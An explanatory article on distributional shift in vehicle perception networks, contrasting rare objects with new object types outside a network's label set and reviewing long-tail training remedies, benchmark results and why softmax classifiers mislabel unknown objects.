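# Rare objects and new kinds of object: two forms of distributional shift in vehicle perception

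## Rare objects, new objects and the data a network learns from

A perception network is a deep neural network that turns data from a vehicle's cameras, lidar or radar into a list of objects, each with a class, a position and an extent. Engineers train it on recordings made up to some date, but the vehicle then drives on roads that contain things the recordings lack and that keep changing. The network can fail on an object there for two reasons. Some objects are rare, such as overturned trucks, which could always have been filmed but appear in few recordings. Others are new, such as electric scooters, which reached city streets after the makers of many driving datasets had finished recording. Both are cases of distributional shift, a difference between the distribution of inputs in the development data and the distribution in operation. Safety engineers disagree about whether to treat them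 as one problem or two, and the answer affects what a manufacturer can do before release and what it has to leave until afterwards.

### What goes in and what comes out

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a widely used public dataset collected by two small electric cars in Boston and Singapore, each with six cameras, one lidar and five radars. Each camera takes twelve images a second at 1,600 by 900 pixels. The lidar, which measures distances with laser light, returns up to 1.4 million points a second. The radars reach as far as 250 metres and measure speed directly, but their returns are sparser and less precise than the lidar's. Camera images show the colours and edges that distinguish a bus from a truck but are poor for measuring distance, while lidar measures distance well but captures colours and edges poorly.

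A network entered in the dataset's detection task receives the last half-second of such data. For each object, it has to return a box (centre, width, length, height and heading), a velocity, a few attributes such as whether a person is sitting or standing, and one of ten classes. Those ten classes are the network's label set, the fixed list of classes it can output.

How engineers fit a network to this task is much the same everywhere, and Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, set it out. They record N examples, each a sensor reading xᵢ with an annotation yᵢ, typically boxes and classes that people have drawn by hand. The network, with adjustable parameters θ, computes a probability for each possible label given the reading. Training changes θ in small steps so as to lower the average loss:

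L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The higher the probability the network gives the annotated label, the smaller the loss on that example. Detectors add terms for the position and size of the box, and average those too. The network learns correlations between pixel values and annotations, without being given a definition of a truck.

Because the loss is an average, every example has the same weight in it. By contrast, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) note in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that safety engineers calculate risk by multiplying how often a situation occurs by how severe its consequences are, so a rare event can matter as much as a common one. In nuScenes, the most common class has about 10,000 times as many annotations as the rarest, ambulances. A network trained on all the classes could get every ambulance wrong with little effect on the average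 loss. If engineers have some examples of a rare class, they can give them extra weight or repeat them more often in training.

The average error over the recordings also serves as an estimate of the average error on the road. This estimate is reliable only if the recordings and the later traffic are independent samples from one fixed distribution, which *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) calls the no-shift condition. Under that condition, a low error on recordings kept aside for testing is good evidence of a low average error in traffic. If the condition fails, the test result may apply to little beyond the recordings.

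### Roads that nobody can list in full

Engineers narrow the problem by declaring an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which they design the system to work. The car industry's shared definition, from the standards body SAE International, covers restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, as well as features of the road and traffic. A car developed for motorways need not cope with mountain roads. But an ODD is a description in words, and the network takes in pixels and laser points. Abrecht and colleagues use the example of a single intersection. Engineers can list its lanes, signs, lights and road users, then the weather, colours and textures, but the combinations of pixels are practically infinite, so the description has to stop at a coarser level of detail.

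*On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019) describes this difficulty in general terms. An open context is an environment with infinitely many characteristics and possible interactions, so no formal description of it is complete. It also changes over time, and features that nobody has met before can appear suddenly, for instance after release. Rare inputs arise because such an environment contains so much, and new object types arise because it changes. Which characteristics matter also depends on the vehicle's equipment. Metal structures may matter a good deal to a vehicle that relies on radar, while heat radiation may be irrelevant until someone fits a sensor that responds to it. A list of difficult objects drawn up for one vehicle will therefore not fully apply to another with different sensors.

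Statisticians sort shifts by which part of the distribution has changed. *Drift Happens* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes but the right label for any given input stays the same; label shift, in which the proportions of the class labels, P(Y), change; and concept drift, in which the right label for the same input changes. The usual driving example of covariate shift, also used in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), is a network trained on daytime images and deployed at night, when the same objects look different.

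Semantic shift is a change in the content itself. The 2025 review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* uses the term mainly for the appearance of categories that were absent from training, and gives the example of a kangaroo for a network trained only on ordinary city traffic.

On real roads, appearance and content tend to change together. Caesar and colleagues tested three detectors on the night-time part of their data. Compared with results on the whole validation set, which was kept out of training, the accuracy scores of two camera-based detectors fell by 55% and 58% in relative terms, and that of a lidar-only detector fell by 36%. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness is unlikely to explain all of the lidar detector's drop. The mix of objects on the street at night presumably differs as well. The training data did include night scenes, which made up 11.6% of the annotated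 frames, but these were evidently too few or too different.

Papers define these terms differently, so it is safer to consider the object itself than to rely on the name of the shift. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) uses "novelty" only for objects outside the predefined classes. It uses "semantic shift" for known classes in an unusual form, such as an overturned truck, or people in winter coats in front of a pedestrian detector trained in summer. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* uses "semantic shift" for a changed relationship between input and label, which is closer to what *Drift Happens* calls concept drift. Under the review's definitions, the overturned truck is a covariate shift because its category has not changed.

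### Two questions about an object

Whether an object existed before the development cut-off is independent of whether its class is in the label set, and all four combinations occur. The development cut-off is the date after which nothing new was added to the data used to train and test this version of the network.

| | Class in the label set | Class outside the label set |
|---|---|---|
| **Existed before the cut-off** | Overturned truck | Sofa on the road |
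| **Appeared after the cut-off** | Car model of unfamiliar shape | E-scooter or delivery robot, for a network that predates it |

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) names the overturned truck and a runaway tyre as two objects that a state-of-the-art detector may miss straight ahead on a motorway. The correct output for the truck is an existing label, "truck", with a box of unusual proportions. The network lacks examples of overturned trucks, which engineers could have obtained from accident footage, on a test track or in simulation if they had thought of it.

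Finding such examples by driving around is slow. Waymo, the robotaxi company, built the dataset *WOD-E2E* (2025) by searching its own driving records for the long tail, the many kinds of input that are each rare but together too frequent to ignore. An automated search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the total, and human reviewers then discarded about 70% of that, leaving 0.03%. Li and colleagues selected 1,057 of the roughly one million scenes in ONCE, a Chinese driving dataset, which is also 0.1%. These figures depend heavily on the criteria. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) ranks situations by their frequency in nuScenes and sets the threshold at 80% of the cumulative total, so all night driving, some 12% of scenes, belongs to the long tail. Whatever the threshold, a search through old recordings can find only what was on the road when the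 cars drove past, so it cannot estimate how common next year's vehicles will be.

A new car model with an unfamiliar shape also has a correct output, "car", and the network may well produce it. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a case is not necessarily difficult because it is rare or was missing from development. But nobody could have filmed the new model in traffic before the cut-off. Willers and colleagues use new vehicles with a different appearance to illustrate how the world shifts over time, while Abrecht and colleagues, in a footnote, place "a strange and rare form of car" in the long tail. The two cars differ in when they reached the road, but they might look equally odd, and the date cannot be determined from the pixels.

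For the sofa, the problem is the label set. Sofas predate cars, and a developer could easily photograph a hundred of them, but a network with the ten nuScenes detection classes has no class for them. More pictures of sofas will not help until somebody adds a suitable class, such as "debris" or "obstacle".

A network trained before e-scooters existed could not have had examples of them in its training data, and it has no class for them. According to Abrecht and colleagues, such a network would generally classify an e-scooter and its rider as a pedestrian, which is understandable because most of what the camera captures is a standing person. A delivery robot has no rider, so even this approximate label doesn't fit it.

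Engineers could have collected examples of an object before release only if it already existed. Even then, the network can't classify the object correctly unless the label set includes a class for it.

The label set is the boundary that engineers draw themselves, and it differs between datasets. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) found at most 23 classes in driving datasets for object detection, against 600 in a general image collection, and limited agreement between the class lists. The dataset with 23 classes is nuScenes, for which Caesar and colleagues chose scenes partly because they contained rare classes such as ambulances and animals. For the detection task, they then merged similar classes, so that adults, children, construction workers and police officers all became pedestrians, and removed every class with fewer than 10,000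 annotations. This threshold excluded animals, ambulances, debris, strollers, wheelchairs and personal mobility devices from the label set, although annotators had already drawn boxes around them.

Many of the objects that CODA counts as novel are not new. It contains 5,937 objects that obstruct or are about to obstruct a vehicle, which Li and colleagues divide into novel instances of common classes (a cyclist, for example) and instances of novel classes (a dog). More than 90% fall in the latter group, but the majority are familiar objects such as traffic cones and barriers. They count as novel because the dataset from which Li and colleagues took their list of common classes has no class for them. The nuScenes detection task has classes for both cones and barriers. One network may therefore be able to name a cone that another cannot, regardless of when cones first appeared on roads.

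The cutoff date that separates old objects from new ones also moves with each new version of a network. The e-scooter is an old object for a network whose data run to this year, though the data may still contain too few e-scooters or the label set may have no category for them. Training data from Karlsruhe won't include kangaroos, but kangaroos existed when the data were collected, and a team planning to sell cars in Australia could have filmed some. The kangaroo is therefore a rare object, like the sofa, rather than a new one.

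### Where safety engineers put the line

Willers and colleagues, all at the supplier Bosch, list nine "safety concerns" about deep networks in perception. Each concern is an underlying issue that can leave the network with a weakness, which some condition on the road then activates. They take this chain of cause and effect from the precursor of the standard ISO 21448. Two of the nine are "distributional shift over time" and "unknown behavior in rare critical situations". They argue that the first would arise even for a perfectly trained algorithm, because the world keeps changing after training ends. The second is about the long tail, an enormous number of individually improbable scenarios that would take an impracticable number of driving hours to capture by chance. They later contrast two kinds of unfamiliar input, those that differ too much from the development data for the network to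 generalize to them and those that include something that did not exist before, such as a new type of vehicle.

Abrecht and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier list, expanded it to fourteen concerns in four groups: the open-world context, the data, the characteristics of the networks, and analysis and evaluation. Both concerns remain under nearly the same names. Shift over time is in the open-world group. Rare cases are in the evaluation group because they are also scarce in the test data, so nobody knows how the network behaves on them.

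This sorting is imprecise. Insufficient coverage of the ODD, another concern in the open-world group, is also largely about rare objects, so the overturned truck appears twice, as a gap in the data engineers collected and as a gap in what they can measure. Shift over time also covers far more than new object types. Abrecht and colleagues include the seasons, the ageing of sensors and changes in fashion. Winter is predictable, and a developer who has a year available can record it before release.

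Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, start instead from the network and list five abilities it lacks: generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility and efficiency. Robustness concerns disturbances of the input, such as dust, raindrops or squashed insects on the lens. Lack of generalisation appears whenever the inputs follow a different distribution from the training data, inside or outside the ODD. Their examples are differences in weather, car brands, pedestrians' clothing and wall decorations, an Asian city for a network trained on European ones, and a camera mounted at a new angle. The overturned truck and the e-scooter would both fall under lack of generalisation.

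In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) adopt this scheme and list rare, novel and adversarial conditions together under generalisation, a limitation they rate as high risk. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, instead lists generalisation and domain shift as separate properties, but Pavlitska and colleagues judged its list less closely tied to the networks' technical behaviour.

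### One category or two

Rare objects and new objects are worth separating mainly because engineers can do different things about each. Willers and colleagues provide the evidence in a table that matches remedies to concerns. For rare critical situations they list five remedies: a well-justified strategy for acquiring data, reliable confidence outputs, testing, close analysis of test results during development, and continuous learning and updating. For shift over time they list only confidence outputs and updating. Developers carry out the other three before release, when even a well-planned data collection cannot include pictures of a vehicle that nobody has built yet.

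Abrecht and colleagues make a related point when they defend keeping overlapping concerns separate. A shift that comes from the sensor data and one that comes from a changing world may share a remedy, such as drift detection, but the changing world lies outside the technical system and no engineer controls it. They would rather include one concern too many than overlook this difference.

Gansch and Adee (2023) give a different argument for separation in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*. They distinguish epistemic uncertainty, where a model has the right parts but inaccurate numbers, from ontological uncertainty, where the model is missing a relevant part. Their example is a camera system built on the assumption that the road contains only cars and pedestrians. They suppose that 60% of the objects it encounters are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something else. Cars and pedestrians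 each get the correct label with probability 0.9 and go undetected with probability 0.045. The unknown objects go undetected with probability 0.7.

With these invented numbers, missed cars and pedestrians together make up about 4% of all encounters and missed unknown objects make up 7%. Unknown objects are therefore a tenth of the objects but well over half of the misses. Further observation would make the figures for cars and pedestrians more precise, but it would not improve those for unknown objects until somebody studied the domain again and extended the model.

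Gansch and Adee divide objects somewhat differently from Willers and colleagues, by whether the model's label set has a class for them. On their account, the sofa is an ontological problem that a developer could have solved before release by adding a class. Willers and colleagues would count the new car model as shift over time, but for Gansch and Adee it is closer to a problem of accuracy, because the label set already includes "car". They concede that the boundary between their two kinds of uncertainty is blurred in practice, and they suggest surprise as a rough guide to which kind an observation involves.

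The best argument for putting rare and new objects in a single category is that the network cannot distinguish between them. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, define a corner case as an input and label whose probability under the training data is close to zero. The definition doesn't depend on when an object first appeared or on a list of scenarios. They object to such lists because what counts as abnormal depends on the data. For example, one taxonomy classes a traffic jam as an anomaly, but the automated systems that BMW and Daimler were selling operated only in traffic jams. Their semantic corner cases deliberately include both unknown variants of known categories and unknown categories. Any corner case, rare or new, stops being one as soon as engineers add it to the training data.

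*A Concept for Efficient Scalability of Automated Driving* (2025) reaches a similar position from the practical side, holding that recognising a shift matters more than determining its exact nature. This is surely right for a moving vehicle, because the safe response to an unfamiliar object ahead is the same whether the object is sixty years old or six weeks old. Apart from updating, the only remedy that Willers and colleagues prescribe for both concerns is a reliable signal of low confidence, which works while the vehicle is driving.

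The unified definition is meant to cover both rare and new objects, but it does not quite do so. For a semantic corner case, Schmidt and colleagues require the probability of the label to be close to zero. If the label is the object's class, an overturned truck does not qualify, because "truck" is a common label. It is not one of their covariate corner cases either, since those involve a change to the whole image, such as fog. The formula singles out objects whose class is missing from the training data, so the definition still depends on the label set. The claim that added data ends a corner case also depends on the label set. It holds for the truck, but it holds for the sofa only if the added pictures are labelled with a class that the network can output.

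Merging rare and new objects into one category does most harm in planning. One remedy that Pavlitska and colleagues propose for unseen objects is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of existing images to the dataset. Turning trucks on their sides in these copies might well help a network recognise an overturned truck, but no alteration of existing images would have produced a delivery robot before anyone had seen one. A manufacturer that treats both as generalisation problems could offer a large and varied dataset as its answer to both, but for the robot it would need a way to notice the new object in the field and a schedule for updating the network.

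## How networks fail on rare inputs

A network can fail on a rare object even when its training data include some examples. Detectors trained on the fuller list of nuScenes classes score far lower on children and strollers than on cars and adults. This happens partly because common objects dominate training, and partly because a few examples show little of what a class can look like.

### From few examples to a wrong output

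For each candidate object, a detector typically computes a score for every class and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of the loss determines how training changes each score. *Adaptive Logit Adjustment Loss for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition* (2021) gives this gradient as p − 1 for the annotated class and p for every other class, where p is the probability the network gives that class. Training on an ambulance therefore raises the ambulance score, and training on a car, bus or truck lowers it slightly.

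Suppose the data contain 10,000 cars for every ambulance, roughly the imbalance in nuScenes, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 for each car but only 0.1 for the ambulance. The ambulance's gradient is 90 times as large as one car's (0.9 against 0.01). But the cars together contribute 100, so the ambulance contributes less than 1% of the total.

All classes share the earlier layers of the network, which compute features such as edges, shapes and textures. Common objects supply most of the gradient, so training mainly tunes these features to tell common objects apart. A feature that separates ambulances from delivery vans does little to lower the average loss. If the features don't distinguish the two, and 1 in 200 such vehicles in the data is an ambulance, the loss is lowest when the network gives each one a 0.5% probability of being an ambulance. The network therefore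 labels them all as delivery vans.

The features may suffer less than this account suggests. *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, a study of image classification, trained the features and the final scoring layer separately and found that class imbalance might not prevent a network from learning good features. The weak point would then be the scoring layer, which takes much less computation to retrain.

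Apart from its effect on the gradient, having few examples of a class also makes it harder for a network to recognise new ones. A large network can memorise five ambulances, with a loss close to zero on them, and still miss one with different proportions and paint. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) similarly argues that a few training examples represent a rare class poorly, and that new members of the class remain widely scattered in the network's feature space.

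Given a rare object, the network may label it as a similar common class, return a box of the wrong size, or score it so low that later software discards it. *SemLT3D* (Vo, Vo and colleagues, 2026) shows a camera-based detector labelling a police officer as an ordinary adult and missing a piece of debris.

### Why average scores barely change

Suppose a subgroup makes up 1 in 10,000 examples, and the network's error on it rises from 5% to 50%. The average error changes by

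0.0001 × (0.50 − 0.05) = 0.000045,

or 0.0045 percentage points. Training has almost nothing to gain by correcting the fault, and a test has little chance of revealing it. In a test set of 10,000 objects, about one would belong to the subgroup. Chance alone would shift an average error of 5% by about 0.2 percentage points from one such test set to another, nearly fifty times the effect of the fault.

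Detection benchmarks usually report average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a detector finds most objects of a class with few false alarms. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Failing on ambulances therefore lowers mAP noticeably if ambulances have their own class, but failing on an unusual kind of car barely changes it.

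Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, measured such a case at Waymo. Their lidar detector had a single class for vehicles, 96% of which were between three and seven metres long. It scored 90.0 AP on these and 60.2 on vehicles longer than seven metres, such as large trucks. The overall score was 89.5, so the 30-point gap on long vehicles lowered it by only half a point. Some of the gap may come from box size, because a detection counted only if its box overlapped the annotated one enough, and a box the length of an ordinary car would cover too little of a large truck.

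### Rare classes, rare variants and rare combinations

Some whole classes are rare, such as emergency vehicles and strollers. The few examples of a rare class may also have to represent very different objects. Vo and colleagues note that "debris" in nuScenes can mean a ladder, a rubbish container or fallen cargo. Other rare classes closely resemble common ones. For example, a police car looks like any other car from certain angles.

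A common class can also have rare variants, like Waymo's long vehicles. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. Counting examples per class would not have revealed this gap, because pedestrians are among the most common classes in driving datasets.

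Finally, familiar objects can appear in an unfamiliar combination, pose or condition. The overturned truck is an ordinary truck in a rare pose. Koopman gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the vehicle should stop, let the person cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the vehicle should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. The training data will contain plenty of people, poles and stop signs, but perhaps very few workers holding a stop sign.

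*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known list of such cases. It sorts them into five levels by how hard they should be, in theory, to recognize as unusual, from the pixel level (easiest) to the scenario level (hardest).

| Level | What is unusual | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Values in part or all of the image | Dead pixels, glare at the end of a tunnel |
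| Domain | The general appearance or setting | Heavy snow, traffic on the left after crossing the Channel |
| Object | A single unfamiliar object | A bear in a residential street, a person with a walking frame |
| Scene | The place or number of familiar objects | A fallen tree on the road, a demonstration |
| Scenario | A sequence of events over several images | A person stepping out from behind a parked trailer |

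The list is useful for planning recordings, and Breitenstein and colleagues wrote their examples almost as instructions for staging a scene. It is less useful for explaining why a network fails, because the object level includes both the person with a walking frame, a rare variant of "pedestrian", and the bear, for which most driving datasets have no class. Whether the fallen tree acts like an unknown object depends on the network. Schmidt and colleagues point out that a known object in an odd place is like an unknown object for a network that relies on location, but is not a corner case for one that recognises objects wherever they are.

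### Rare but easy, common but hard

Some rare classes are easy to detect. *VERIA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats motorcycles, bicycles and construction vehicles as the rare classes among the ten in the nuScenes detection task. Without synthetic examples, a detector using both lidar and cameras scored 69.9 AP on motorcycles, 54.0 on bicycles and 28.4 on construction vehicles. It scored 57.2 on trucks, which are far more common than motorcycles. Motorcycles all have much the same shape, whereas construction vehicles include bulldozers, excavators and cranes. This difference probably explains much of the gap between their scores.

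Other objects are difficult no matter how often they appear. A distant car behind a hedge may return only three or four lidar points, and adding more such cars to the training data would not increase that number. Jiang and colleagues use this distinction between rare and hard objects to search for new training data. Rare objects are those the network is uncertain about because its training data has too few examples, and more data can reduce that uncertainty. Hard objects are those for which the sensor has received too little information.

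Researchers tested the distinction between rare and hard objects by varying how they chose objects for people to label. Long vehicles made up 2.6% of the objects picked at random and 13.7% of those on which five separately trained detectors disagreed most. The share rose to 24.6% when the researchers also discarded objects more than 50 metres away or with too few lidar points, which suggests that much of the detectors' disagreement had been about hard objects. In another trial, they selected objects for which the detector's output was wrong or uncertain. This favoured hard cases, and the retrained detector scored only 34.1 AP on long vehicles.

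A child completely hidden behind a parked car is an extreme case, since the image contains no information about the child. Schmidt and colleagues distinguish such situations from gaps in the data because the remedy is to drive more slowly past parked cars.

### Giving existing examples more weight

The cheapest remedies use only the data that engineers already have. Repeating rare examples (resampling) and giving them extra weight (loss weighting) have nearly the same effect. With loss weighting, the weight w is larger for rare classes:

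L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ w(yᵢ) log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Abrecht and colleagues suggest that the weights could reflect severity as well as frequency, so that training penalizes a missed pedestrian more than a missed traffic cone.

Both methods increase a rare class's share of the gradient, but showing the network the same ambulance a hundred times does not teach it what other ambulances look like. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that rebalancing has had limited success and has often worsened performance on common classes.

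Logit adjustment, which Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment*, introduced, corrects the scores instead. A logit is the raw score f_y(x) that the network gives class y for input x. If π_y is the share of class y in the training data, the adjusted network outputs the class with the highest value of

f_y(x) − τ log π_y

where τ sets the strength of the correction. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives the version with τ = 1 from Bayes' rule. The probability a network learns for a class is proportional to P(x | y), how well the input fits the class, multiplied by π_y, how common the class was in training. Subtracting log π_y removes the second factor and leaves the first.

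With 10,000 cars for every ambulance, this adds about 9.2 to the ambulance's score relative to the car's. The network then outputs "ambulance" whenever its unadjusted probability for "ambulance" is more than one ten-thousandth of that for "car". An object with unadjusted probabilities of 99.9% for "car" and 0.1% for "ambulance" is therefore labelled "ambulance". If those probabilities are accurate, that label will be wrong 999 times in 1,000. Such errors are expected because the formula minimises the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates of all classes, so all the ambulances together count for as much as all the cars. Engineers who can't accept so many false ambulance detections have to choose a smaller τ.

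Engineers can also apply the correction during training by adding τ log π_y to the scores inside the loss, which enlarges the gradient from rare examples. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) presents the two forms as alternatives for a collection with 6,472 images of one species and five of another.

*How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) shows the trade-off between common and rare classes in its results on CIFAR100-LT, a set of small images of everyday things in which the most common class has 100 times as many examples as the rarest. All the networks compared used the same augmentation method. Resampling gave 64.3% accuracy on common classes and 18.2% on rare ones, and logit adjustment gave 62.4% and 26.1%. Combining them raised accuracy on rare classes to 31.4% but lowered it to 48.7% on common classes, and gave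 the lowest overall accuracy of the three. In a vehicle, that loss would outweigh the gain if the common classes were cars and pedestrians.

*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* points out that the derivation of logit adjustment also assumes each class looks the same in training and in use. This assumption tends to fail for rare classes, because a few examples can't represent a class well enough. The correction also doesn't help with rare variants within a class. A long lorry and a small car both belong to the class "vehicle", so they have the same π_y and receive the same adjustment.

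### Finding or making more examples

If the problem is too little variety, engineers need new examples. Jiang and colleagues started with 10% of the scenes in Waymo's public dataset labelled by hand and the rest labelled automatically, and a detector trained on these labels scored 43.6 AP on long vehicles. To find objects worth labelling, they combined the filter for hard objects with a second model, trained to estimate how densely the training data cover the region of feature space around each object. After annotators labelled 1,268 of the selected objects, about 3% of the remainder, the score rose to 57.1. With 6% labelled, the detector matched one trained entirely on hand labels.

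The rarest examples in the ranking included a motorcycle underneath a trailer, a loading ramp and several bounding boxes that annotators had drawn wrongly. Labeling mistakes are unusual too, so a search for rare objects also finds them, and a person has to check the results.

Searches like this need a large fleet, and they depend on existing software. The rules for selecting *WOD-E2E* scenes used automatic detections, tracks and maps, for example to find vehicles that cut in. These rules could easily miss an object that the detector had missed, although Waymo's team also selected some scenes by hand and used a language model to search for unusual objects.

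Training on new examples does not always fix the failure. Koopman cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's vehicles to stop for school buses, and suspects that bad behaviour is harder to correct in end-to-end systems, which learn to turn sensor data directly into driving actions.

Synthetic examples cost less than new recordings, but they need checking. Lee and colleagues used a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to describe a particular type of each object, such as one kind of excavator, and give its dimensions. An image generator then painted the object into a real street scene. Another vision-language model checked that the object was of the right type, plausible in size and position, and free of visible defects. Finally, software estimated the object's depth, converted the object into artificial lidar points, and rejected it if its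 dimensions were more than 50% off.

About 550,000 candidates were generated for nuScenes, and between 71% and 77% passed, depending on the models used. Each candidate took nearly four seconds to process on a data-centre chip. Adding the accepted objects to the training data raised the AP of the detector that used lidar and cameras from 54.0 to about 60 on bicycles, and by two or three points on construction vehicles and motorcycles, without a general loss on common classes. A lidar-only detector did worse with objects added without either check than with the older method of pasting real objects from one scene into another.

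Lee and colleagues did not test the rarest classes. In their second dataset, from the ride-hailing company Lyft, the validation data contained only one emergency vehicle and two animals, repeated over many nearly identical images. A score based on one emergency vehicle is weak evidence of how well a network would detect others.

### Frequent and infrequent classes in recent detectors

Two papers from 2026 measure the gap. Both use 18 nuScenes classes, including most of the ones that the usual detection task merges or leaves out, and group them by how often they occur. The table shows mean AP for each group. StreamPETR, CenterPoint and CMT are earlier detectors that the papers use for comparison.

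| Detector | Sensors | Frequent | Medium | Infrequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR | Cameras | 53.3 | 28.5 | 3.2 |
| SemLT3D (Vo and colleagues) | Cameras | 50.9 | 34.6 | 6.0 |
| SemLT3D with a larger pretrained image network | Cameras | 62.1 | 40.6 | 20.8 |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 76.4 | 43.1 | 3.5 |
| CMT | Lidar and cameras | 79.9 | 53.0 | 4.8 |
| FOMO-3D with an image detector trained on driving data (Yang and colleagues) | Lidar and cameras | 80.1 | 55.6 | 12.2 |
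| FOMO-3D with an image detector trained on web data | Lidar and cameras | 79.9 | 59.6 | 27.6 |

CMT and the full version of FOMO-3D score the same on frequent classes, but on infrequent ones CMT scores 4.8 and FOMO-3D scores 27.6. A buyer who compared them only on frequent classes, such as cars and adults, would see little difference.

SemLT3D gives groups of related classes their own small sub-networks. It also trains the detector to imitate CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. Here, too, scores rose for infrequent classes, by 2.8 points, and fell for frequent ones, by 2.4. With eight sub-networks instead of four, infrequent classes reached 8.2 and frequent classes fell to 48.0.

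Some of the errors behind the low scores are objects that the detector found but mislabeled. FOMO-3D scores 90.7 on adults and 29.8 on children, and the previous best method scored 8.8 on children. In one scene from Yang and colleagues, a lidar-only detector finds a child but labels the child an adult. The benchmark counts this as an error, and it matters if the vehicle should allow for less predictable movement from a child, but the vehicle would still have detected a person.

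### Whether larger pretrained models narrow the gap

Larger pretrained models have narrowed the gap considerably. The clearest evidence comes from FOMO-3D, in which Yang and colleagues at the self-driving company Waabi compared two versions of their system with different image detectors for proposing objects. One used a conventional detector trained on driving images with much the same class imbalance as nuScenes. The other used OWLv2, which detects whatever objects a written prompt names. OWLv2 learned from over 10 billion pairs of images and text from the web, which has many images of objects that are rare in driving data, such as strollers. Switching to OWLv2 hardly changed the score on frequent classes but more than doubled the score on infrequent classes, from 12.2 to 27.6.

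The camera-only results are consistent with this. When Vo and colleagues replaced the image network in SemLT3D with a larger pretrained one, infrequent classes gained nearly 15 points, about five times their gain from the method itself. Frequent classes gained 11 points, so the larger network helped both groups, and the trade-off reported in the paper disappeared.

FOMO-3D still scores more than 50 points lower on infrequent classes than on frequent ones. It also does not run in real time, and Yang and colleagues recommend using it to label recordings rather than to drive, until someone trains a smaller model to reproduce its results. Web data also help with some classes more than others. OWLv2 produced so many false alarms for debris and barriers that the team left both out of the model's prompts.

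The evidence is weaker for driving as a whole. *WOD-E2E* tests whether a system plans a sensible path through rare situations, not whether it detects each object. Human raters score three possible paths for each scene from 0 to 10. A system receives a path's score if its plan stays close to that path, and the score falls as the plan strays, down to a minimum of 4. Poutine, which was built on a pretrained vision-language model, scored 7.99, the best of the entries reported with the dataset in October 2025. AutoVLA, built on the same family of models, scored 7.56, and a lightweight network without a language model scored 7.54. The dataset contains only rare situations, so these scores cannot show whether any of the systems drives worse in rare situations than in ordinary traffic.

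## How networks fail on object types outside their label set

A network that mistakes an ambulance for a delivery van may have an "ambulance" class, which more examples can teach it to use. But for an object type outside the label set, such as a sofa or an e-scooter rider, every class it can output is wrong. Ordinary training makes the network divide all its probability among its classes and teaches it to treat anything without an annotation as background. These two features largely determine whether it gives the object a wrong label or misses it.

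### Why the network has to give a wrong answer

Many detectors first propose regions of the image that may contain an object and then compute a logit for each class in each region. At this step there is usually one extra class, "background", for regions that contain nothing of interest. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

These probabilities add up to 1 whatever the region contains. Suppose a network that predates e-scooters has four classes and computes the following logits for an e-scooter rider.

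| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 4 | 54.6 | 78.1% |
| Cyclist | 2.5 | 12.2 | 17.4% |
| Background | 1 | 2.7 | 3.9% |
| Car | −1 | 0.4 | 0.5% |

The network outputs "pedestrian" with 78% confidence. This means that "pedestrian" fits much better than the other three classes, but not that it fits well. The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits. If all four logits were lower by 10, the evidence for every class would be far weaker, but the probabilities would be the same. Abrecht and colleagues warn against reading softmax values as the probability that a prediction is correct, because the calculation assumes a closed world with a fixed set of classes.

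*Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) describes the same problem, in which a network has to assign an unknown object to a known class and often does so with high confidence. *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021) cites a study by Dhamija and colleagues that found this behaviour in the leading detectors of the time.

Some detectors score each class separately, so the scores need not add up to 1. Such a detector can give an object outside its label set a low score for every class. Later software then discards the region, and the object goes unreported.

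A vehicle that treats an unknown object, such as a sofa, as background may drive into it. Ordinary training encourages this error. Engineers annotate the objects in the label set, and the training procedure uses the remaining regions as examples of background. *GOOD* (2022), a paper on detecting unfamiliar objects, explains that an unannotated object counts as background in the loss, so the network treats similar objects as background when it is in use. For example, a detector trained on the nuScenes detection task, which has no class for strollers, incurs a loss whenever it reports a stroller as an object.

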